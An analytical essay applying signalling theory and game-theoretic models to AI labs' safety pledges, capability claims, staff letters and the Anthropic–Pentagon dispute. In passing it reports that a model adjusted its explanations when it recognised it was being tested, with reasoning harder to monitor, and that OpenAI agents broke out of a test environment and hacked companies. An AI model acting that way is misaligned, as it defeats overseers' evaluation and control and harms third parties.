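# How AI labs and their staff signal commitment, and whether the signals escalate

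## The labs, their staff and the audiences they address

A small number of companies, called labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, known as frontier models. The best known labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded and which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, part of Alphabet; Meta; and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The labs compete for money, customers and researchers. They also make public promises about how carefully they will work and claims about what their models can do. Their employees sign letters, resign and issue warnings of their own. Signalling theory, a part of game theory used in economics and biology, studies how acts like these can convey something about one party that another cannot check, and when the other party should believe it.

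### What outsiders cannot see

Nobody outside the labs can rank them with much confidence. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX at the start of June 2026, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead could be fleeting. By the autumn, the blogger thezvi thought the practical quality of Anthropic's models had gone through a rough patch, as he wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Both judgements rest on revenue and on products that anyone can buy, but a lab's best model may not be for sale. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes how Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. By November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed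 that their strongest internal models could no longer be released safely, according to an Axios article in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). If they are right, outsiders can learn less and less about where each lab stands from the products on sale.

A lab's care is harder to see than its models' capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists what the danger from a model depends on: the safeguards against misuse and how the developer tests them, how carefully the developer trains the model, how well it can look inside the trained model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so he has reasons to frame the danger this way, but the list is fair, and everything on it happens inside the lab, where outsiders can't easily see it.

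In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model (the first and largest stage of building one) from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the November date or will see the work begin. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had mentioned a delay in a share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus gives outsiders a reason to believe the lab but no way to observe the delay directly, and that is about as much as they can get.

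Sometimes the lab itself cannot tell clearly how safe its model is. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports OpenAI's own test results for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model. On one internal benchmark, the share of misaligned outcomes, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, fell from 18.8% for the previous model to 3.4%. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and that the model had begun to recognise when testers were watching it and to adjust its explanations. Even a reader who trusts OpenAI completely therefore cannot tell how much of the measured improvement is real.

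### The basic terms

A signal is an observable act from which an audience infers something it cannot see directly, such as how careful a lab is. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applied the idea to AI developers and stressed that a company cannot choose which of its acts count as signals. Anything visible can be a signal, including what the company leaves out. For example, Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 has 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, against 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A reader might infer unusual candour from that, but thezvi inferred nearly the opposite from the same document because it treats existential risk briefly and in language that names no one responsible.

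The simplest formal model in Rosenstock's paper has one sender and one receiver. The sender sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails and sends one of two messages. The receiver sees only the message and guesses how the coin landed. Both earn the same reward if the guess is right. Neither player gains by misleading the other, so with some trial and error they settle on a code, and it makes no difference which message means heads.

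A careless lab gains if people take it for a careful one, so it will send any message a careful lab sends, as long as it gains more than it loses by doing so. Once it does, people can't use the message to tell the two apart. Rosenstock uses "fakeability" to describe how hard it is to send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to indicate.

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or by breaking. When Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in November 2026 that he looked forward to working with governments to get the balance right, he may well have meant it, but it is hard to think of an event that would show he had gone back on it. Cheap talk need not be false, and it works perfectly in the coin game, but it fails where the speaker would say the same thing whether or not it was true.

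A costly signal is one that an audience believes because an insincere sender would lose more than it gained by sending it. In an October 2026 post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a good part of a lead of several months. A lab that cared only about its lead would not have done that. The inference is weaker if Anthropic would have had to wait anyway, for example because it lacked the chips to serve the model, and outsiders cannot rule that out. Rosenstock also notes that a signal costly enough to be informative may be too costly for a company that has to survive against competitors.

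A commitment is a promise about one's own future conduct. Anthropic, for example, has said that after training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. How credible a commitment is depends on what the lab would lose by breaking it.

Matching is a lab's adoption of a commitment because a rival has made it. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators continuing access inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a great idea and said that OpenAI would follow suit. (Whether he did it *because* Anthropic had is a matter of inference, as it nearly always is.)

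A ratchet is a sequence in which each move raises the level that rivals must meet and the level does not fall back. In a hypothetical example, one lab waits 14 days before putting a new model to work on its successor, a second responds by waiting 30 days, a third responds by waiting 60, and none of them ever shortens the wait. If all three waited 14 days, they would only be matching each other. A ratchet can also run downwards, if each lab's loosening gives the next a reason to loosen and no lab tightens again.

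### Who is listening

Investors buy a share of future profits, so they reward growth and technical lead. The law also entitles them to candour. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its gains in capability relative to competitors and cost it revenue. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School described the company as asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. The website The State of AI notes, as most coverage did not, that Anthropic had discussed existential risk for five years with little consequence, and even some benefit to its brand, until it had to do so in a document that carries liability. It is not clear how investors weigh such warnings. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its training delay made the news, but the stock was joining MSCI's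 global indexes that day, which forces index funds to buy, and Tech Trenches concedes that nobody can separate the two effects.

Customers mostly reward usefulness. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company as saying that it grows when individuals find Claude valuable and then push for it at work. Anthropic's carefulness affects this kind of growth only to the extent that users notice it. Two business clients bring in about a fifth of the company's revenue, and clients of that size could in principle ask for more than a good product.

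There is better evidence that safety practices help a lab with recruits, though it comes from an interested party. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such messages those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls the general effect a "race to the top". He claims that customers and the media have a similar effect, but only "sometimes". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts the mechanism because candidates who want a job at Anthropic have reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of, so rivals may be misreading what recruits want. This seems right to me about the incentives, but the mechanism still works if rivals adopt a good practice because of that misreading.

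Governments have conflicting aims. The Trump administration does not want to lose ground to China, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the administration's resistance among the obstacles to any coordinated slowdown. Yet the Mythos disclosure in April pushed the same administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. Governments are also the only audience that can impose rules on a lab's competitors, which makes labs' warnings to them suspect. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large firms can afford but start-ups cannot. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the labs' views on safety are sincere, but that commercial considerations are also a major factor.

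Rival labs use these signals to decide how fast to develop AI. A lab that learns of a competitor's restraint can match it or exploit it. Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing. The public and the press respond with attention and trust, and they do so early. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported the labs' statements of 12 September and said the day might go down as the one when AI changed. Eleven weeks later, the Ya Libnan article found no new laws and no real enforcement.

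One act usually reaches several of these audiences, and a lab can describe it differently to each. Anthropic told investors about its training delay as a risk to the business and, a month later, described it to the public as a step towards safer development.

### Pledges and claims, firms and people

Labs send two main kinds of message, safety pledges and capability claims. A safety pledge is a promise about what the lab will do, and an audience can test it only when the situation it covers arises. A capability claim is a public statement about what a lab's models can do or soon will do. Customers can test it in an afternoon if the model is on sale, but hardly at all if it is not. Labs often send both kinds of message together. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed in the same announcement that Claude was writing more than 80%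 of its internal code. Anxious readers take that figure as a reason to pause, though investors may take it as a sign of which lab is ahead.

Firms and individuals give up different things to send a signal. A firm gives up revenue or lead time, or takes on legal exposure, while an individual gives up salary, shares, career prospects or friendships. Audiences listen to individuals partly because they have worked inside the labs. Personal and company signals can be hard to separate, however. Amodei publishes his essays on his own website, but he and his six co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The company also lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Staff letters can be similarly ambiguous. Altman said that OpenAI had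 helped to shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed.

### From 2018 to late 2026

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018. Former OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and other labs promised their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Events came much faster in 2026. Anthropic disclosed Mythos on 7 April, and OpenAI issued new principles on 26 April. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June and called for a pause mechanism on 4 June. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked at least two companies. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition followed. In September Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. Amodei published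 *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their own statements within hours.

### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race without time for safety precautions. It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements,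 but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

Such a promise is presumably meant to reduce the pressure to cut corners, which labs in a race face because coming second is so much worse than coming first. If the second-place lab will join the leader, the leader has less need to hurry and the lab behind has less reason to gamble on overtaking it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause, along with the cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

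For the promise to work, though, the leading project has to believe it, and the wording gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI would decide whether the other project was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and would estimate the odds of success for a competitor whose best models it could not see. The stated trigger is only a "typical" one. The promise also required no sacrifice from OpenAI in 2018 or in any other year when no rival was close, so an audience could learn little from it about what OpenAI would do when one was.

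On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five new principles in *Our principles*, and the promise is not among them. He wrote instead that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He was predicting cooperation, without saying what would trigger it or committing OpenAI to stop. Euronews (2026) took the change to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the Charter containing the old promise was still on the company's website in June. OpenAI had also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

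The timing is awkward because, five weeks after Altman's new principles, Axios reported that Anthropic led OpenAI in business sales. A lead in sales is not the same as being close to AGI, and OpenAI might have denied that the old condition applied. But for the first time in years, whether it applied would have been a serious question.

### What the evidence has to settle

Competition could explain both what happened to the Charter's promise and why labs made stronger promises in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, allows for both effects: he warns that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and says that Anthropic set out to make safety something on which companies compete. But the labs may also have acted alike because they were reacting to the same events. Berkowitz reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.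 They may have been answering Amodei, but they had also all just lived through the same summer, with the same break-in and the same resignation in the news.

These explanations for a new promise or claim by a lab or its staff predict similar headlines but different details. If competition is raising commitments because labs match one another, later pledges should copy the terms of the first, and labs with more to lose among recruits or customers should move sooner. If competition is eroding pledges, labs should loosen them when a rival pulls ahead and cite that rival as the reason. If shared alarms drive the pledges, labs should move together after an incident, whether or not a competitor has moved, and gradually return to their earlier positions as the alarm fades.

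## What makes a pledge believable

Careless labs can copy careful ones. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gave economists a precise way to describe this kind of problem, through the example of what an employer learns from an applicant's education. The employer can't see how productive each applicant is, but education can sort them even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as productive people find it easier to acquire.

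In Spence's numerical example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1, counting money, time and effort, and the second group half as much. The employer picks a level of education, pays 2 to everyone who reaches it and 1 to everyone else. If the level is between 1 and 2 units, only the more productive workers find it worth reaching. The employer later sees that the new staff are as productive as it expected, so it keeps hiring in the same way.

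### Careful and careless labs

Suppose that labs also come in two types, careful and careless, and that outsiders can't tell them apart. A lab can make a pledge of strength s, such as s weeks of safety testing before each release. Keeping the pledge costs the lab k times s, where k depends on its type. Spence's critical assumption is that signalling must cost the worse type more, so k has to be higher for the careless lab. That is plausible here, because a careful lab would have run most of the tests anyway, while a careless one has to hire testers and delay sales of its product.

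If the audience believes the pledge, the lab gains B, in the form of sales, recruits or gentler regulators. The careless lab profits from pledging whenever B is greater than its k times s. The weakest pledge that separates the two types is therefore

s* = B / k(careless)

At that strength the careless lab only breaks even, and the model assumes it then stays silent. In an invented example, k is 1 for the careful lab and 4 for the careless one. If B is 8, a pledge of strength 2 is enough. The careful lab gives up 2 and keeps a net gain of 6, while the careless lab would have to give up 8 to gain 8.

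| Case | Value of the audience's belief (B) | Careful lab's k | Careless lab's k | Weakest separating pledge (s*) | Careful lab's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Trust becomes more valuable | 20 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Imitation becomes cheaper | 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The pledge grows from 2 to 5 when trust becomes more valuable and from 2 to 4 when imitation becomes easier, although no lab has become more careful. Trust might become more valuable because labs are about to sell shares or bid for public contracts, and a careless lab will then accept a greater burden to gain that trust. Imitation might become easier if, for example, a chip shortage forced every lab to delay its releases anyway, so that a promise to delay added little burden for a careless lab. The careful lab would then have to promise twice as much to send the same signal, and would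 end up worse off.

Observers therefore can't conclude from strengthening pledges that labs are getting safer. The growth can also reverse. In the model, the pledge shrinks again as soon as B falls back to 8, so keeping it at the higher level would take something outside the model, such as an audience that treats any weakening as a confession.

The threshold is also only a minimum. With B at 8, any pledge between 2 and 8 separates the types, because the careful lab still comes out ahead. Spence found the same thing in the job market, where infinitely many levels of education would work and each confirms what the employer already expects. Raising the level within that range hurts the productive workers and tells the employer nothing new. If the public came to expect six weeks of testing where two would do, careful labs would pay for the other four without becoming any more believable. (The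 extra weeks might still be worth having. Spence assumed that education adds nothing to productivity, whereas longer testing may find real faults.)

In Spence's job market, employers eventually find out how productive their staff are, which corrects their mistakes. But the public may learn which AI labs were careless only when something goes badly wrong, so a mistaken belief about what a pledge means can last for years. Spence also had in mind numerous senders who appear in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but the few frontier labs make promises to the same audiences repeatedly, so breaking one can damage their reputation.

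### When every lab makes the same pledge

Careful and careless labs will send the same signal if sending it lowers their payoffs less than staying silent would. Suppose that half of all labs are careful, and that a lab whose type the audience can't determine gets a payoff of 4, half of B. A pledge of strength 0.5 lowers the careful lab's payoff by 0.5 and the careless lab's by 2. If the audience assumes that any lab refusing to pledge is careless, both labs do better by pledging and the audience learns nothing, an outcome economists call pooling.

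A careful lab can raise its net gain from 3.5 to 6 by offering a pledge of strength 2, which the careless lab won't copy. This depends on the audience noticing and understanding the difference, which is hard when the pledges are long technical documents. But if the public already thinks that more than three quarters of labs are careful, a careful lab would gain more than 6 with no pledges at all, so it would prefer that pledging had never started.

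In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 leading AI companies, covering product safety, security and public trust (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). Because all 15 made the same commitments, signing doesn't show which company is the most careful. It might distinguish them from companies that refused to sign, but the terms presumably had to be acceptable to the most reluctant signatory. Each company's later conduct is better evidence of how careful it is.

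### Tied hands and sunk costs

Political scientists have a similar problem with governments, which have reason to exaggerate their willingness to fight. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a leader can make a threat or promise credible. The leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that will bring punishment at home if it is broken. A lab sinks costs when it builds a testing facility that it can't resell, and ties its hands when its chief executive publicly promises not to release a model before the tests are complete.

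In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. One advantage of tying hands is that a leader who keeps the promise incurs no penalty. The risk of war is greater because a leader who would be penalized for backing down may be unable to do so when it would be wise. Labs face a milder version of this problem. A lab that has publicly promised to stop at some threshold may have to stop even if the threshold turns out to be based on the wrong measure, or else be blamed for a sensible change of policy.

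Fearon was puzzled that leaders sometimes bluff, since his model implies that they shouldn't. One possible reason is that the punishment is smaller or less certain than the model assumes. If a lab would gain 10 by breaking a promise, and there is only a 50% chance that anyone will notice, the penalty has to exceed 20 to deter it.

The penalty for breaking a pledge may also shrink relative to the gain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes a "power shift" problem, in which a commitment has to hold in a future where the sender is far stronger than it is today, and sums that look large now may look trivial then. An aggressive state could therefore feign restraint until it had the advantage, then break its commitment. The paper also describes a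 "type shift" problem, which arises because standard models assume that the sender's character is fixed, but governments change personnel and people change their aims.

They write about states, but both difficulties seem to apply to labs almost unchanged. Losing customers is a serious threat to a lab that depends on subscriptions, but a much smaller one to a lab that thinks it is a year away from automating most of the economy. A careful lab can also replace its chief executive or gain shareholders with other priorities, so a costly signal from 2023 is evidence about the people who ran the lab then.

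### Four ways of paying

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this theory to AI. It sets out four mechanisms, which Quek presents in full in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). Quek noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on keeping the promise. Combining these possibilities gives four mechanisms, including two that the earlier literature had not separated out, instalment costs and reducible costs. Instalment costs are fixed costs that the sender will incur in the future. Reducible costs are incurred immediately, but the sender can recover some or all of them by keeping its promise.

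| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, often in stages | None | Continuing to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender recovers some of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models |

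Reducible costs are attractive because they can produce the difference between types that Spence's model relies on. A lab that really wants to check its models recovers some of what it spends on interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, because they improve its checks. A lab that only wants to look careful recovers less. CSET's summary defines a costly signal as one for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down. Strictly, that describes only tied hands, so its list of four kinds of costly signal is more useful than the definition.

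Instalment costs are weaker than sunk costs in one way, because the sender can stop paying them. Quek points out that a promise of future payments may need tied hands to support it. OpenAI, for example, promised resources to a team working on how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Jan Leike, who jointly led the team, left the company in May 2024, saying that management had no intention of providing those resources. OpenAI then disbanded the team, according to Fortune (2024).

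Quek also tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that Country X was threatening war against Country Z over territory, and that X's signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. With sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, but a high-cost signal was. With reducible costs, credibility rose at each step.

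This suggests that labs gain little from slightly inconvenient pledges, unless the pledge works like a deposit that they get back by behaving well. But the participants were members of the public reading about imaginary countries, and Quek told them what each signal cost. Readers of a lab's pledge have to estimate the cost themselves, usually without seeing the lab's accounts. They also have to estimate what the same pledge would cost a different kind of lab. Spence's model depends on that comparison, but the experiment left it out.

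An audience must also learn what an act means before it can infer anything from how much the sender gave up to do it. Rosenstock argues that statements of commitment signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them also reliably behave well. This connection can arise without anyone planning it. In one standard model from evolutionary game theory, each generation of senders copies whatever did best in the previous one, and a convention with a slight early lead spreads until everyone uses it. If the labs with long safety documents attract the best researchers, other labs will start writing them too. Rosenstock warns that such copying can also break the connection, because companies that know which sign the audience rewards can produce it without the behaviour.

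### Claude, ChatGPT and a boardroom dispute

In a case study on the release of large language models, *Decoding Intentions* contrasts Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude with OpenAI's releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Anthropic waited until another company had released a similarly capable product, and the report treats this as evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to set off. It classes the delay as an instalment cost because Anthropic was giving up future revenue it could not recover.

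OpenAI also sent a signal when it published a system card with GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks and the tests it had undergone. Researchers valued the card, but according to the report, it did little to persuade a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be an inconspicuous research preview, but it alarmed competitors so much that they looked for ways to speed up or avoid their own safety reviews. Google created a "green lane" for getting products out faster.

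The praise for Anthropic rests on a fairly generous reading of its decision to hold back a model. Such a delay restrains a race only if rivals don't hear about it and hurry to catch up. The delay also led some people to expect further restraint, though Anthropic had made no binding promise of it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a critic's claim that the company's leaders led early investors and staff to believe it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as a frontier model. Whether or not the leaders gave that impression, the original delay could show only that Anthropic was willing to forgo revenue at the time, not that it had adopted a permanent policy.

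Helen Toner, who co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, was on OpenAI's board when it came out. According to a New York Times report summarised by Futurism, Altman reprimanded her in an email and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker account in which Altman then allegedly spoke to the other board members one by one to get Toner replaced. In that account, the members compared notes and concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting this.

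The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned four and a half days later, after pressure from Microsoft and from OpenAI's staff, and Toner lost her board seat. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative, and described the arguments as normal boardroom debate. The paper was at most one cause of the dismissal. The Decoder, relying largely on a source familiar with the events, attributes the dismissal to the board's wider loss of trust in Altman.

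Altman's complaint about the paper makes sense in terms of signalling, whatever one thinks of his conduct. A board member has access that outsiders lack and normally has reason to praise her own company. Regulators could therefore reasonably give more weight to Toner's unfavourable comparison of OpenAI with a competitor than to the same comparison from an outside academic. Judging by the email, OpenAI's management thought a reputation for care mattered a good deal at that moment, at least with regulators.

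### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 is a harder test of the theory, because refusing actually hurt the company. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The figure was a ceiling, and Google, OpenAI and xAI won similar awards. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States.

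On 26 February Amodei rejected the government's final offer. He said he would prefer to keep serving the Pentagon with the two safeguards in place, but would otherwise help it move to another supplier. Duffy's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* describes the response. The next day Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. President Trump announced a government-wide ban. Within days, federal agencies said they would stop using Anthropic's tools, and several defence contractors began switching to its competitors.

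The formal determination that Anthropic was a supply chain risk came on 3 March under two separate laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation, Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. By mid-November Anthropic was challenging that ruling, and government contractors that relied on its models still faced legal risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

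The courts also differed on what the government had punished. The California court found that it had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the Washington court found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order, and that the order had no connection with the company's advocacy. If the California court is right, the government punished the public signal itself, and a lab that refused quietly might have lost only its contract. If the Washington court is right, any lab that refuses such a term runs the same risk, whether or not the public hears about it.

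How much the refusal reveals about Anthropic depends on the harm it expected to suffer in February, which was probably less than the harm it did suffer. The contract was small for a company that investors valued at close to $1 trillion when it filed to list its shares in June. Duffy thinks Amodei did not expect the government to label Anthropic a threat to national security. But more than a week before the deadline, a senior defence official had told Axios that the Pentagon would make the company "pay a price", so Anthropic knew it was risking more than the contract, even if it misjudged how much more.

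Shortly after Hegseth's statement, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It claimed to have secured everything Anthropic had asked for and more, including limits on mass domestic surveillance, on directing autonomous weapons and on high-stakes automated decisions. If that is true, the Pentagon was willing to accept such limits, and Anthropic's refusal set the two labs apart less than it seemed to. Duffy is sceptical because OpenAI can enforce the limits only by terminating the contract, and the government had just shown what it might do to a supplier that walked away. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* says that the Pentagon signed deals with competitors willing to accept fewer restrictions, which doesn't fit OpenAI's description. thezvi's *AI #162* notes that OpenAI also made a gesture of solidarity with Anthropic, but Duffy found that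 Amazon, Google and the big defence contractors said almost nothing.

It is much harder to say what Anthropic gained. Its reputation for caution survived. Duffy calls it "arguably America's most safety-conscious frontier company", and the title of Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* presents caution as an asset. Anthropic also led in sales by June, but this doesn't show that the refusal won it any customers, because the lead has other possible explanations, including its early focus on business customers and the announcement of Mythos.

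The refusal is harder to interpret if it paid off commercially. In the model above, only the careful lab makes a pledge of strength 2 when the audience's belief is worth 8. When belief is worth 20, the same pledge earns the careful lab 18 and the careless lab 12, so both make it. An outsider who sees a lab make a pledge and then prosper can't tell which situation it was in. Profit doesn't prove the lab was insincere, since careful labs profit in the first situation too. But a cynical lab that foresaw the publicity might also have refused the Pentagon.

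This case also doesn't fit a simple division into careful and careless labs. Spence noted that a characteristic can be informative for some kinds of job and useless for others, and the same is true of pledges. Days before the designation, Anthropic had dropped the central commitment of its own safety framework, citing its competitors. It kept its limits on how customers could use its models but loosened its rules on which models it would train. The refusal is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic cares about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but weak evidence about how it would handle a dangerous model of its own.

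Rivals may also have learned from the government's reaction. Suppose the authorities impose a penalty of 10 on any lab that takes a public stand, when being believed is worth only 8 to the lab. Even the careful lab will then stay silent, and the public will lose its only way to tell the two types apart.

### Closing the lab

Some people worried about AI argue that a leading lab should shut down and announce that it is doing so because AI could end the human race and nobody knows how to make it safe. This would be costly signalling at its most extreme. Labs often reply to such demands that if they stopped, someone else would build the same systems. Supporters of closure answer that governments would find it hard to ignore a company that gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and that other labs would see that restraint was possible. They concede that one closure probably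 wouldn't produce global coordination, but they think it is more likely to work than continuing to race while doing some safety research.

Closing down would be a hard signal for a careless lab to imitate. A closed lab can't gain sales or recruits from the signal, so a profitable lab would close only if it cared about the outcome for its own sake. But a lab about to run out of money could imitate the signal, because it has almost nothing to lose by closing and would much rather blame the danger of AI than its own finances. In replies to the argument, some people predict that the public would take a closure by OpenAI or Anthropic seriously, but would regard one by almost any other lab as an elaborate excuse for a failed business.

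A more serious objection is that if only the most careful lab is willing to shut down, the industry loses that lab's safety research and influence, while the careless labs remain. Supporters answer that labs' safety research isn't reducing the danger by much. They also suggest a less drastic version, in which the lab stops building more powerful models and spends its remaining money on safety research and on getting others to coordinate. It could study existing models and negotiate for access to newer ones. The lab would give up nearly as much as by closing and would do more good in the meantime, but rivals would have to open their models to a lab that has just called their products lethal.

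Investors might sue a lab that shut down. Supporters of closure think the law would probably allow Anthropic to shut down because it is a public benefit corporation, but they are less sure about OpenAI. In either case, they consider fear of lawsuits a poor reason to risk everyone's life.

Anyone who thinks a lab should close under some circumstances, but not yet, has to explain what those circumstances are and how others could know that the lab would go through with it. A lab could commit itself by publishing its conditions in advance. But the promise would require nothing of the lab until the conditions arose, and the lab would probably be the one to decide whether they had, just as OpenAI's old promise to stop competing left that decision to OpenAI.

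## How one lab's pledge leads rivals to match it

Anthropic published its first safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities will trigger which safeguards, in September 2023. By February 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each published one too. The order of events is not enough to show that Anthropic's framework led its rivals to make equally strong and lasting commitments. A lab can publish a weak imitation, publish for reasons unrelated to its rivals, or drop the policy a year later.

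### Three tests for a ratchet

A later pledge adds to an upward ratchet only if it passes tests of strength, cause and permanence.

A lab's pledge matches a rival's earlier pledge in strength if it burdens the lab at least as much as the earlier pledge burdened the rival. If one lab promises six weeks of testing and another then promises two, the second lab has made the same kind of pledge but hasn't matched the first.

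One lab's pledge causes another's only if the second lab made its pledge because of the first. Outsiders can't see the second lab's motives, so they have to look for indirect evidence, such as copied wording, a short delay between the pledges, or a change of mind by a lab that had resisted the idea until its rival adopted it. If the second lab had already drafted its pledge before the first lab announced one, the pledge doesn't count, however soon it is published.

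Permanence means the pledge is hard to withdraw, because doing so would break a law or a contract or anger an audience. Otherwise the level of signaling would fall back once trust became less valuable, as it does in Spence's model.

A sequence can pass some of these tests and fail others. If a new law made every lab evaluate its models for eight weeks, the level would rise and stay up, but no lab's pledge would have caused the rise.

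### Why a rival would copy

Labs have the simplest reason to match a rival's pledge when they compete for the same recruits or customers, or for the favor of the same regulators. Suppose ten researchers are choosing between two labs, each researcher is worth 1 to the lab that hires them, and four of the ten will go wherever the safety pledge is stronger. The lab with the weaker pledge loses all four but gets two back if it matches its rival, so matching is worth up to 2. It will copy the pledge only if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than that. It also needs to copy only what the researchers notice, so a thin policy is enough if they know whether a lab has a safety policy but never read it.

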